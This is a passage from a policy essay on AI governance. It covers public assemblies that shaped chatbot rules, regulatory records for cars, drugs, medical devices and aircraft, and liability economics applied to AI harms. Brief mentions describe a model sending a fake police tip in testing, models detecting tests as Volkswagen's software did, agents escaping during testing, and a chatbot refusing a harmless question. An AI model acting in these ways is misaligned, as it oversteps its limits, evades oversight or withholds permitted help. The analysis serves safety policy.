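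The participants spent the first day learning about AI and agreeing on rules for discussion. They then chose five issues and drafted 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and labels for work made by humans. They also wanted to limit AI systems' power to make decisions by themselves.

Forty people are too few to measure public opinion. Even for a perfectly random sample of n people, the margin of error around a 50% result is about

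1.96 × √(0.25/n),

which is 15 percentage points for 40 people and three for 1,000. An assembly is therefore useful mainly for its reasons and proposals.

Deliberative polls use larger samples. James Fishkin, now at Stanford, developed the method in the late 1980s, according to Democracy Technologies. Organisers survey the participants, give them a balanced briefing, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. The participants don't have to reach agreement. Large online exercises often leave out the discussion.

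| Method | Usual size | What people do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poll | About 1,000 | Answer once | Percentages |
| Deliberative poll | Several hundred or more | Answer, study, discuss, answer again | Percentages, and how they changed |
| Citizens' assembly | About 40 to 150 | Study and discuss for several days | Joint recommendations |
| Large online exercise | 1,000 or more | Vote on statements or rank answers | Ranked statements or preferences |

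### A chatbot trained on public votes

Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public to write one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults used an online platform called Polis to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

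The researchers didn't simply count votes. Software sorted participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and each statement's score was

P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

Suppose group A has 80% of the participants. A statement that 98% of A and 70% of B support has 92% support overall but scores only 0.98 × 0.70 ≈ 0.69. A statement that 90% of A and 85% of B support has less support overall, 89%, but scores 0.77. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so only the second statement would get in. The formula protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also favours rules that hardly anyone would dispute.

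They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the concepts in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public put more weight on objectivity and on helping people with disabilities. The public model showed less bias than the other model on all nine social dimensions in a standard test and did about as well at language and maths. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists accept that it happened, while the other model refused to answer.

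The organisers made many choices. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, wrote 21 statements to start the voting, and removed most of the statements participants submitted, judging them to be duplicates, nonsense or otherwise unsuitable. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot had no way of doing so. Agents now can, and the public's view would have been useful before Anthropic's models sent a fake tip to the police during testing.

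The public model was an experiment, but in 2024 Anthropic took a principle on respect for disability rights from this research and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore says that a small internal team wrote it with input from Claude and a few outside experts, but not from the public. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* calls the document the "final authority" on how Claude should behave.

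### OpenAI's rankings and Meta's forums

OpenAI also began in 2023, giving $100,000 each to ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 that applied, to develop ways to gather public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

In OpenAI's next large exercise, reported in *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw five to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each one. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

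Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed rule changes, and OpenAI decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models may write political material for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted it to allow more political material tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass manipulation. It put off a decision on erotica for adults.

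OpenAI had a good reason to be cautious about tailored political messages, because someone ranking four answers to one prompt has no reason to consider the effects of a campaign sending ten million such messages. But that limitation is a weakness of the method, since the participants never discussed the problem with anyone, and OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with them.

Meta's Community Forums come closer to deliberation. The company has run most of them with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

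| Date | Participants | Countries | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Nearly 6,500 | 32 | Harassment in virtual reality |
| October 2023 | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | Chatbots |
| October 2024 | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | AI agents |
| November 2025 | 503 | India, US | AI agents |

In the 2023 forum, people who had never used ChatGPT were generally more cautious than those who had, but Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that the two groups' views generally moved closer together during the discussions. Some of their disagreement may have come from inexperience, although people in discussion groups also tend to move towards agreement for social reasons.

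Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for the 2025 round. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that participants were happy for AI agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to those uses if the agent protected their privacy or had to get their approval before finishing a task. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing. Stanford planned another forum with more companies for late 2026.

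It is hard to find anything these forums changed. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the findings but no resulting product or policy. Even if a company now added an approval step, the forum might not be the cause, since OpenAI's Operator agent already asked users to confirm purchases in January 2025. The latest forum also had less than a tenth as many participants as the first, while Meta's AI assistant had grown to reach about a billion people a month.

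### A law in Taiwan, and a Belgian panel that met too late

Public deliberation had its clearest effect on law in Taiwan, where scammers were using deepfakes of famous people in online advertisements. In March 2024 the government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers asking what to do. It chose 447 volunteers who matched the population, and they met online in 44 groups of about ten. According to Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, AI only facilitated the discussions, and participants had to persuade the others in their group before an idea could go forward.

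*Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, Tang's website, says that 85% of the assembly agreed on three measures: label unsigned advertisements as probable scams, make platforms liable for losses from deepfakes, and slow down services that refuse to comply. In an interview on archive.tw (2025), Tang said the legislature passed one law in May and another in July, and that deepfake advertisements had since almost disappeared.

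This is the organiser's own account, and the government might have passed similar laws anyway. But the timing is impressive, and the assembly had advantages that company forums lack. A ministry that could propose legislation ran it, and the problem was narrow. No party had a majority in the legislature, so evidence of broad public support was especially useful.

Belgium had less success with a panel on AI during its presidency of the EU Council. It invited 16,000 people and selected 60, who met over three weekends between February and April 2024. The European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March, between the first and second weekends, so the panel could not have changed it. Press Club reported that participants were worried that EU policy didn't adequately address deepfakes and AI's environmental effects. An organiser told Democracy Technologies that the aim was "not to replace the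 role of legislators".

### How much risk, and who measures it?

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, recommends assemblies for choosing values, deciding how much risk to accept, and judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Assemblies are much less suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialist skill and sometimes secret information. Officials have to act quickly in an emergency, but an assembly could set limits on their powers in advance.

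A panel of randomly chosen citizens that met a year before the jailbreak of Fable 5 could have recommended how long officials may keep a model offline and what evidence they must publish. A panel can also consider harm to strangers, which a customer choosing a chatbot has little reason to do. But no such panel could have worked out over a weekend whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act sets no fixed limit on catastrophic risk, since large enough benefits could outweigh the risk. An assembly could set a limit, such as a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe from any one model (an invented figure). Experts would then estimate whether a particular model's risk was below that limit.

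If one team of experts puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 and another at 1 in 1,000, the limit alone doesn't settle whether to release the model. Citizens can't tell which team is right by talking it over, but they can choose a rule for such cases. They might use the higher estimate, require more tests before anyone decides, or average the two estimates, which gives about 1 in 2,000 and would block this model.

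### Who sets the agenda, and who has to listen?

A panel's organisers choose the question, the briefing and the experts, and these choices can shape the answer. For *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) observed the Belgian panel and an earlier EU panel on virtual worlds. They call both "citizenwashing", meaning officials used the public to lend legitimacy to policies they already had. The panels included demonstrations that resembled a trade show, and their conclusions largely matched existing EU technology investment policy, which big companies had lobbied to shape.

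Petit and Oleart accept that agreement with existing policy isn't a problem in itself. People might like the policy. The Belgian participants also raised concerns the AI Act had neglected, so the organisers evidently didn't control everything the participants said. But nobody can tell from two panels what the same people would have concluded after a briefing from trade unions and critics of the industry.

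Organisers can reduce this problem by letting outside groups check the briefing, as Stanford did in 2025, and by letting opposing sides choose some of the experts. An oversight committee alone may not satisfy critics, since the Belgian panel had one and was still criticised. The organisers should also have no stake in the result. In Switzerland, an AI research centre organised an assembly that later asked for long-term research funding. The participants may well have wanted that anyway, since 57% of respondents in the earlier survey trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies.

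Even a fair process achieves little if nobody has to act on its recommendations. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the French climate convention's proposals "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. Other governments have made stronger commitments. British Columbia agreed in advance to hold a referendum on whatever voting system its citizens' assembly recommended, and in 2005 the proposal won 57.7% of the vote, just short of the 60% it needed. Since 2019, Belgium's German-speaking region has had a permanent council of randomly selected citizens that chooses topics for new assemblies. The regional parliament has to debate the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any of them.

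An AI company could promise to adopt any rule that both opinion groups strongly supported, unless the company published a safety reason for refusing. OpenAI's refusal to adopt a rule on tailored political messages would probably qualify for that exception. A company could later withdraw such a promise, as several developers withdrew their pledges to pause, so a law would make it more dependable.

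Binding mandates create a problem of their own, because voters can't remove people chosen by lottery. Petit and Oleart quote the philosopher Cristina Lafont: "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." This is a strong argument against letting an assembly overrule a parliament, but a weaker one against letting it take a decision from a company's executives, whom the public can't vote out either. A referendum or a vote in the legislature would answer most of the objection in both cases.

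### Can an assembly set the pace for the world?

The Americans who wrote rules for Anthropic's experiment had no authority to speak for users in India or Nigeria, and OpenAI's participants all had to read English. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) proposed a global assembly alongside local ones. If such an assembly divided 100 seats by population, India would get about 18, China 17 and the United States four. That would represent the world fairly, but the American government might not accept the assembly's advice on American companies.

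A global assembly would also take years to organise. In August 2026 Landemore suggested starting with something faster and adding to it in stages:

- AI companies use their chatbots to ask people everywhere what they want from AI, and produce a draft set of principles within months.
- People from many countries discuss and correct the draft online, with AI facilitators.
- Local and national assemblies meet, and a global assembly approves, changes or replaces the result.

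She admits that the companies would control the models that summarise the public's answers, and that AI models tend to narrow the range of human moral views. The discussions among people are supposed to correct this, but they come later, when the early draft could be hard to change. She expects the final text to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, though governments face some consequences for ignoring it.

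Smaller exercises can be quick. Taiwan's assembly deliberated for a day, and the second law passed about four months later, but that is a long time at the pace of progress METR has measured. A standing assembly would save the time spent recruiting people and teaching them the basics. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends one for the UK. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee called for an assembly on AI in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

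Writing with Tang in September, Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argued that a global assembly could help labs and governments slow down together. They think the race is less like a prisoner's dilemma than a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Nobody prefers the hare, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will settle for it. With invented numbers, one lab's results might be:

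| | Rival takes care | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Lab takes care | 50 | 20 |
| Lab hurries | 45 | 30 |

If q is the chance that the rival takes care, the lab does better by taking care when

50q + 20(1 − q) > 45q + 30(1 − q),

or when q is above two-thirds. Each lab therefore needs good evidence that its rival is being careful. Landemore and Tang want outside evaluators to supply the evidence and an assembly independent of the labs and governments to be a witness that all sides can believe.

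That works only if hurrying alone is worth less than slowing down together. In the earlier example of two labs, the one that hurried alone got 70 instead of 50, so it would race even if it were certain its rival would be careful. An assembly might make racing more embarrassing, but a lab or government that expected to win would still race unless it faced a large enough penalty.

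## What does the record of cars, drugs, medical devices and aircraft show?

A developer that raced ahead could face a refused licence, a recall or a lawsuit. No government has used any of these on frontier AI for long enough to measure the effects, but governments have used all three on other products for decades, and economists have studied the results.

| Product | Before sale | After sale, besides lawsuits |
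|---|---|---|
| Cars, United States | The maker certifies its own cars | Spot tests, recalls and fines |
| Cars, EU | An authority approves each type of car | Checks and recalls |
| New drugs, United States | The FDA approves the drug after clinical trials | Warnings and withdrawals |
| Medical devices, United States | Anything from registration to full FDA approval, depending on the risk | Incident reports and recalls |
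| Airliners, United States | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design, but the maker's employees do much of the checking | Compulsory repairs and grounding |

### Cars

American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal standards and sell them without any official's approval, according to *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* by the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group. In Europe, an authority must first verify that each type of car complies. The American Automotive Policy Council, which represents US carmakers, calls the American approach "trust-but verify". The US regulator can pick any new car from any dealer's lot, test it, and fine the maker if it fails.

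In *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles* (2015), Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues examined how well cars built to each region's standards protect the people inside. They used detailed crash records to build two models, one for European cars and one for American cars. Each model estimated the chance that someone in a front seat would be seriously injured or killed, given factors such as the speed and direction of the impact, the person's age and seat-belt use. They then applied both models to the same set of crashes. Comparing the two regions' death rates would have been misleading, because Americans and Europeans drive on different roads and have different kinds of crashes.

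| Set of crashes | Risk in European cars | Risk in American cars |
|---|---|---|
| Front and side crashes in Europe | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Rollovers in Europe | 10% | 6.7% |
| Rollovers in the United States | 13% | 7.1% |

European cars did better in front and side crashes and American cars did better in rollovers, but the uncertainty is large. For front and side crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 8.4 percentage points in favour of European cars to 5.9 points against them. The study also can't isolate the effect of self-certification, because the two regions also differ in the content of their standards, buyers' preferences and crash-test ratings. A carmakers' trade group paid for the research. Still, if letting makers certify their own cars were a serious mistake, American cars would probably have done worse in both kinds of crash.

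The main dispute is over whether Europe and the United States should accept each other's cars. ETSC asks in its *Briefing on risks to the EU vehicle market and road safety* how Europe would regulate automated driving features in American cars, since the EU has no central authority for vehicle safety or crash investigation. An evaluation of the EU's approval law by the consultancy CSES found no support for copying the American system. People expected that system to create uncertainty, require many more checks after sale, and make insurance expensive because of the risk of lawsuits. These are opinions, not measurements, but they point to self-certification's need for a regulator and courts that can punish manufacturers for bad cars.

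Official approval can miss deliberate cheating. Volkswagen's diesel cars won government emissions approval in both Europe and the United States because their software detected the official test and cut pollution during it. Outside researchers exposed the problem by measuring the exhaust on the road.

### Drugs

Before 1962 the FDA could block a drug it considered unsafe, but it had limited time to do so. Under those rules it kept thalidomide, a sedative, off the American market. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe, Congress passed a law in 1962 that removed the time limit, required companies to prove that a drug worked, and gave the FDA control over trials on people.

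The best-known estimate of the law's cost comes from Peltzman (1973), *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with an active compound never sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs varied with the size of the drug market and spending on doctors. His model projected about 41 new drugs a year without the law, so he attributed the entire shortfall of about 25 a year to it. He concluded that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, and estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

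In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected that this model included only the demand for drugs. Companies might already have made the easiest discoveries. Thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious, and safety tests might have become more sophisticated and expensive even without the law. They compared the United States with Britain, which went through the same changes but didn't require proof that drugs worked until 1971. The table shows how many new drugs each country's companies discovered and introduced per million dollars of research.

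| | 1960–61 | 1966–70 | Fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.232 | 0.039 | 5.9 |
| Britain | 0.408 | 0.144 | 2.8 |

If American research would otherwise have declined as Britain's did, the law accounts for the remaining factor of

5.9 / 2.8 ≈ 2.1.

It therefore roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. Using fuller models, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that it multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3, which accounted for more than a third of the total rise in costs. They thought this was an underestimate because Britain had also tightened its rules somewhat in 1963 and British companies wanted to sell in America.

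Regulation probably reduced drug innovation a great deal, though it doesn't explain the whole decline. Neither calculation includes the injuries that the law prevented. Nobody knows how many of the drugs that never reached the market would have been dangerous, and the harm from one drug as harmful as thalidomide could outweigh the benefits of many modest improvements.

Two studies found that drugs the FDA approved close to a deadline had more safety problems later. The FDA has worked to deadlines since 1992, when drug companies began helping to pay for its reviews. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, a 2008 study led by Daniel Carpenter covered 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004. Of the 97 approved within two months of a deadline, 14% later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the other 216. FDA officials disputed the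 study. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined a longer period and again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before a deadline. They suspected that officials were skimping on the last stage of review, when they settle the label and the risk-management plan.

Difficult applications may also be more likely to take until the deadline, which would explain part of the pattern. Carpenter and colleagues added that deadlines could still be worth having if patients get good drugs sooner. But the problem extends beyond legal deadlines. In a Cato Institute brief, Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li report that regulators worldwide tend to approve more drugs at the end of a month or year, and they link this rush to safety problems. They suggest spreading approvals out,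 or holding some drugs from busy periods for a second review.

### Medical devices

American law sorts medical devices into three classes. The makers of Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, usually only have to register. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, usually go through a process called 510(k), in which the maker shows, often with laboratory tests alone, that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Class III devices, such as implanted pacemakers, generally need full approval based on clinical evidence. In a survey of mostly young companies, the average cost was $24 million for 510(k) clearance and $75 million for full approval.

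Critics of 510(k) say similarity is a weak test of safety. If each new device only has to resemble the previous one, a series of small changes can produce a quite different device that nobody has tested on patients. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, recommended phasing the process out.

The recall figures seem to support the opposite conclusion. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) followed every new device that reached the market by either route from 2008 to 2017.

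| | 510(k) | Full approval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled by the end of 2019 | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Had a recall of the most serious kind | 0.8% | 5.2% |

After adjusting for time on the market, fully approved devices were 2.7 times as likely as 510(k) devices to have a recall, and 7.3 times as likely to have one of the most serious kind. Earlier studies had mostly found the opposite. Many simply counted recalls, and 97% of recalls involve 510(k) devices because nearly all devices are of that type. Some probably counted each later modification of an approved device as a new device, which would have made full approval look safer than it was.

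The FDA reserves full approval for the riskiest devices, so these figures don't show that full approval makes devices more dangerous. A faulty pacemaker can kill its owner, and officials watch pacemakers more closely than wheelchairs. To measure the effect of the review itself, a researcher needs to compare similar devices that get different reviews.

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, found such a comparison in the FDA's decisions to move some types of device into a lower class while leaving others where they were. His method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the unaffected devices from the change in the devices that moved. If yearly injuries fell from 10 to 5 among devices that moved and from 10 to 9 among the others, the estimated effect would be

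(5 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −4.

When the FDA moved devices from Class III to Class II, patents and applications for new devices rose by 140% to 315%. The change in serious incidents wasn't statistically significant, although Rogers's preferred estimate pointed to more hospitalisations. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* described the safety results for these devices in an earlier draft of that paper as mixed and somewhat noisy.

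Surprisingly, when devices moved from Class II to Class I and no longer needed clearance, yearly hospitalisations were 61% to 71% lower than Rogers would otherwise have expected. He attributes this to lawsuits. FDA clearance had given manufacturers a legal defence against injured patients, and they lost it when the FDA stopped reviewing their products. Safety improved mostly at large companies, which had more to lose in court than small ones that could go bankrupt. In 2015 the FDA deregulated another group of devices whose makers had already lost the defence, and safety didn't improve.

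Rogers studied established products that the FDA had decided needed less review, so his results don't support abolishing review for new ones. Newer types of device tended to become less safe after moving down a class. He estimated that the move stopped harming safety once a type had been on the market for about 30 years (from Class III to Class II) or 63 years (from Class II to Class I). Both estimates are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to scattered data.

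Full approval also misses many faults. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reported on a study of 193 high-risk devices that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2023. About 35% had a serious recall, typically 2.6 years after approval, but the main trials had typically lasted only six to nine months. Most recalls resulted from problems that existed before sale, such as bad design, yet few features of the devices or their trials predicted which ones would be recalled.

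Changes after approval add to the risk. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, described a study of 373 approved devices with 10,776 later modifications, or about 29 each. Devices with more modifications per year had more recalls.

### Aircraft

The FAA must certify an American manufacturer's new type of airliner before airlines can fly it. But the agency delegates part of this work to manufacturers, under a programme that Congress requires. Employees of companies such as Boeing check their employer's designs on the government's behalf. Good Morning America reported that critics consider this a conflict of interest.

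The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), a Lion Air plane crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed in March 2019, killing all 157. In both cases, new flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

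The main official account, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic majority's staff on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed both Boeing and the FAA. ASIS, an association of security professionals, summarised two of its findings about delegation: Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA didn't tell it important information, and FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would react to this kind of fault within four seconds, but a Boeing pilot took more than ten in a 2012 simulator test, and the company didn't tell the FAA.

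Better inspectors might not have been enough, because the plane met the rules. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe," said Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman. The investigation covered only one aircraft, so it can't establish how delegation performs in general. The FAA has delegated work to manufacturers' employees for decades, and between February 2009 and January 2025 no large American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. In December 2020 Congress kept the delegation programme but gave the FAA more control over those employees.

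The FAA's power to act after planes were sold didn't prevent the second crash either. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded it three days after the Ethiopian crash.

### Does liability stop companies from inventing things?

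Liability's effect on innovation seems to depend on how much liability there is. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that among American manufacturers, low to moderate liability costs went with more innovation, while very high costs went with less. At the average level in their sample, liability raised research spending relative to a company's size by 15%, so a company that would have spent 2% of its revenue on research would spend 2.3%. This is probably because moderate liability makes it worthwhile to design a safer product, while extreme liability makes it worthwhile to leave the market.

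Liability can harm companies that nobody has sued, as it did with medical implants. In the early 1990s, after a manufacturer of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients whose implants had failed sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for them. Suppliers earned little from implants and faced large legal risks, so some stopped selling to implant makers. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that innovation in the affected implants then fell sharply, while patenting in polymers, the suppliers' own field, did not change significantly. Congress gave such suppliers legal protection in 1998.

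Ordinary lawsuits have narrower effects. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, by Galasso and Luo, examined leading device companies. After lawsuits over one category of device, both the defendants and their competitors introduced fewer new products in that category. They didn't cut back in other categories, and they patented as much as before. This suggests that the companies kept doing research but became more selective about what they sold. Rogers has more direct evidence of a change in direction. After devices lost their legal protection, a type of device was roughly twice as likely to have a patent emphasising safety in a given year.

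Nobody knows where frontier AI would fall on Viscusi and Moore's curve. Compensation for a small accident is probably on the rising part. The $10 billion punitive award in the example based on Weil's proposal could easily be on the falling part. If the law made every company involved liable for the full amount, a cloud provider might react as the implant suppliers did.

### Updates, copies, uses and tests

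AI models change much faster than any of these products. The 373 approved devices had about 29 modifications each over periods of up to 14 years, and an AI developer can make that many changes in a few months. Requiring full approval for every update would stop most updates. A rule like 510(k) would be quicker, but a little extra training can give a model a new ability. A developer would therefore have to show that the new version behaves like the old one, not just that its design is similar. The developer would also have to compare each version with one that had passed a full set of tests, because otherwise small changes could add up unnoticed. Fast updates also make repairs easier, as with Waymo's cars, while a patient with a faulty implant may need surgery.

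A bigger difference between cars and open-weight models is that nobody can recall copies of the models. The American car system works because carmakers can trace a faulty car through registration records after sale, so it is a poor guide to open-weight models.

Car and aircraft standards also assume a known use. Drugs are a partial exception, since American doctors may prescribe a drug for illnesses it wasn't approved for, but a doctor still chooses the patient and the dose. Most uses of a general-purpose model involve no equivalent of the doctor, which is one reason Carpenter and Ezell doubted that drug rules would fit AI.

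AI tests are still immature, which weakens the arguments both for and against licensing. Rogers found that early deregulation could reduce safety, and frontier models are far younger than 30 years, so opponents of licensing can't use his results to argue that new models need no review. But review works best when regulators know what to test for, and the 737 MAX was approved under established rules that failed to catch the danger. An AI model may also detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's software did, so tests before release need to be backed by monitoring in normal use.

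Some institutional lessons apply to AI better than the numbers do. The FAA never heard about the ten-second simulator test, so if private auditors or company employees examine models for a government, the law should require them to report alarming results to it directly. Deadlines can protect developers from endless delay, but a short fixed period, such as the 45 days in Warner's bill, could put officials under the pressure Carpenter and colleagues describe. Rogers's results are also a reason for caution about Ball's plan to give certified developers legal protection. For some devices, weak government clearance combined with a legal defence led to worse safety than no clearance and full exposure to lawsuits.

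Peltzman's estimate probably overstates the losses AI review would cause, because drug trials take years, while Congress has considered AI reviews of 21 to 45 days. The estimate would be more relevant if the government required long trials or rejected many models.

We can't tell from these studies how well a rule prevents a very rare catastrophe, because they rely on having enough failures to compare. Dubin and colleagues had more than 3,000 recalled devices to analyse, and even the research on drug withdrawals had enough cases. Nuclear power is a closer parallel, but it has both licensing and insurance, and there have been too few accidents to separate their effects.

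## Which risks need review before release?

Past recalls can't settle how to handle a disaster that has never happened, but economists have worked out which features of a risk favour lawsuits and which favour rules in advance. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four:

- who knows more about the risk, the company or the government
- whether the company could pay for the harm
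- whether it might escape a lawsuit
- what it costs to run the courts or the agency

Liability lets a company choose its own precautions, so it works well when the company understands the risk better than officials do. It is also usually cheaper, because courts act only after an accident, while an agency has to check every company, including those that would never have had one. Safety rules work better when a company couldn't pay damages or victims are unlikely to sue, because the threat of liability is then weak. Shavell thought actual law broadly followed this pattern.

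### A precaution that costs 50

Suppose a precaution costs 50 and cuts the chance of a 1,000 loss from 10% to 2%. It reduces the expected loss by 8% × 1,000 = 80, so society gains 30 from it. A company that would have to pay the full 1,000 takes the precaution. A company with assets of 500 can't lose more than 500, so it would save only 40 by spending 50, and it doesn't take the precaution. A rule requiring the precaution helps if enforcing it costs less than 30.

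The chance of escaping a lawsuit has the same effect as a shortage of money. Let A be what the company can pay, up to 1,000, and q the chance that victims succeed in making it pay. The company takes the precaution only if

0.08 × q × A > 50, or q × A > 625.

A company able to pay the whole 1,000 will still skip the precaution unless q is above 62.5%. This matters for the largest AI developers, which can pay for all but the worst accidents, because victims may never trace an accident to them.

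Officials can also choose the wrong precaution. If this one really cut the chance of an accident only to 7%, it would save 30 and cost 50, and requiring it would waste 20. Let r be the chance that the officials have judged it correctly, and let enforcement cost 5. The rule is then worth having if

30r − 20(1 − r) > 5, or r > 50%.

### Bad advice, a cyberattack and loss of control

The table applies Shavell's factors to three kinds of harm from AI.

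| | Bad advice to one user | Large cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | The developer | The developer about the model, the government about attackers and weak targets | The developer, but it can't measure the risk well either |
| Can the developer pay? | Yes | A giant perhaps, a start-up no | Not in the worst cases |
| Might it escape a lawsuit? | Often, if the loss is small | Often, because attackers hide their methods | Perhaps, and after the worst cases there may be no courts |
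| Which costs less to run? | Courts | Roughly equal, since an agency would review only a few developers | An agency, though it would need rare experts |

Nearly every consideration favours dealing with bad advice after release. An agency can't check a chatbot's answers on every subject beforehand, and a developer can afford to compensate someone who paid a tax penalty because of a wrong answer. Hardly anyone will sue over $300, but an attorney general can bring one case on behalf of thousands of such users. The developer can also correct the fault in a day.

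It is harder to decide whether the risk of cyberattacks calls for review before release. Victims could recover damages from a rich developer if they could prove which model the attackers had used, but they usually can't. The government also knows things the developer doesn't, such as which hospitals run obsolete software, and there are few developers to review. So there is a good case for reviewing models with strong hacking skills before release. There is also a good case for keeping liability, because officials won't think of everything a developer should do.

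Shavell's usual reason for trusting the developer to choose its own precautions is weak for loss of control, because the developer can't measure the risk and so can't choose the right precautions. This is also the risk whose damages the developer would be least able to pay. Both points favour a rule set in advance, but the rule has to apply before the developer uses the model internally, because an agent can escape during testing.

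Van der Merwe and colleagues also mention harms, such as election interference, that don't involve physical injury or property damage. No individual voter has much of a claim, so q is close to zero. Shavell's factors therefore favour rules over lawsuits, but not necessarily review before release, because testers can't observe a model's effect on a future election. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over tort law for frontier AI if they had to pick one.

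### Why rules and lawsuits can work better together

Governments can use both liability and safety rules, and economists have given several reasons for doing so. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen studied companies that don't know how much care a court will demand. Under negligence law alone, this uncertainty can lead companies to take too much or too little care. A safety rule can correct the problem, and it should be less strict than it would be without lawsuits. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a paper with the same title, later found that the result needs one more, fairly mild assumption.

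A rule that requires only standard tests can achieve most of the possible benefit. In the earlier example of a possible $1 billion accident, standard tests cut the combined cost of precautions and expected harm from $30 million to $15 million, and another month's work on safeguards cut it to $14 million. A start-up with $100 million in assets would do neither. Requiring only the tests would give society $15 million of the possible $16 million gain, and a developer facing full liability would do the extra month's work anyway. If officials instead required three months of extra work, the combined cost would be $26 million.

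A minimum standard helps only with developers that would otherwise be too careless. It does nothing when a developer fears lawsuits so much that it holds back a useful model. It also loses much of its value if meeting it protects a developer from lawsuits, because the extra month's work then brings the developer no benefit. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts normally treat compliance with safety regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, unless a legislature has decided otherwise.

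D'Antoni and Tabbach give a different reason in *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*. They show that when money can't fully compensate victims, as with death or serious injury, the best policy may combine rules with negligence liability. Their model assumes potential victims can affect their own exposure to the danger. A patient can ignore a chatbot's medical advice, but people have no comparable way to avoid a large cyberattack.

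### How much is it worth to wait and learn?

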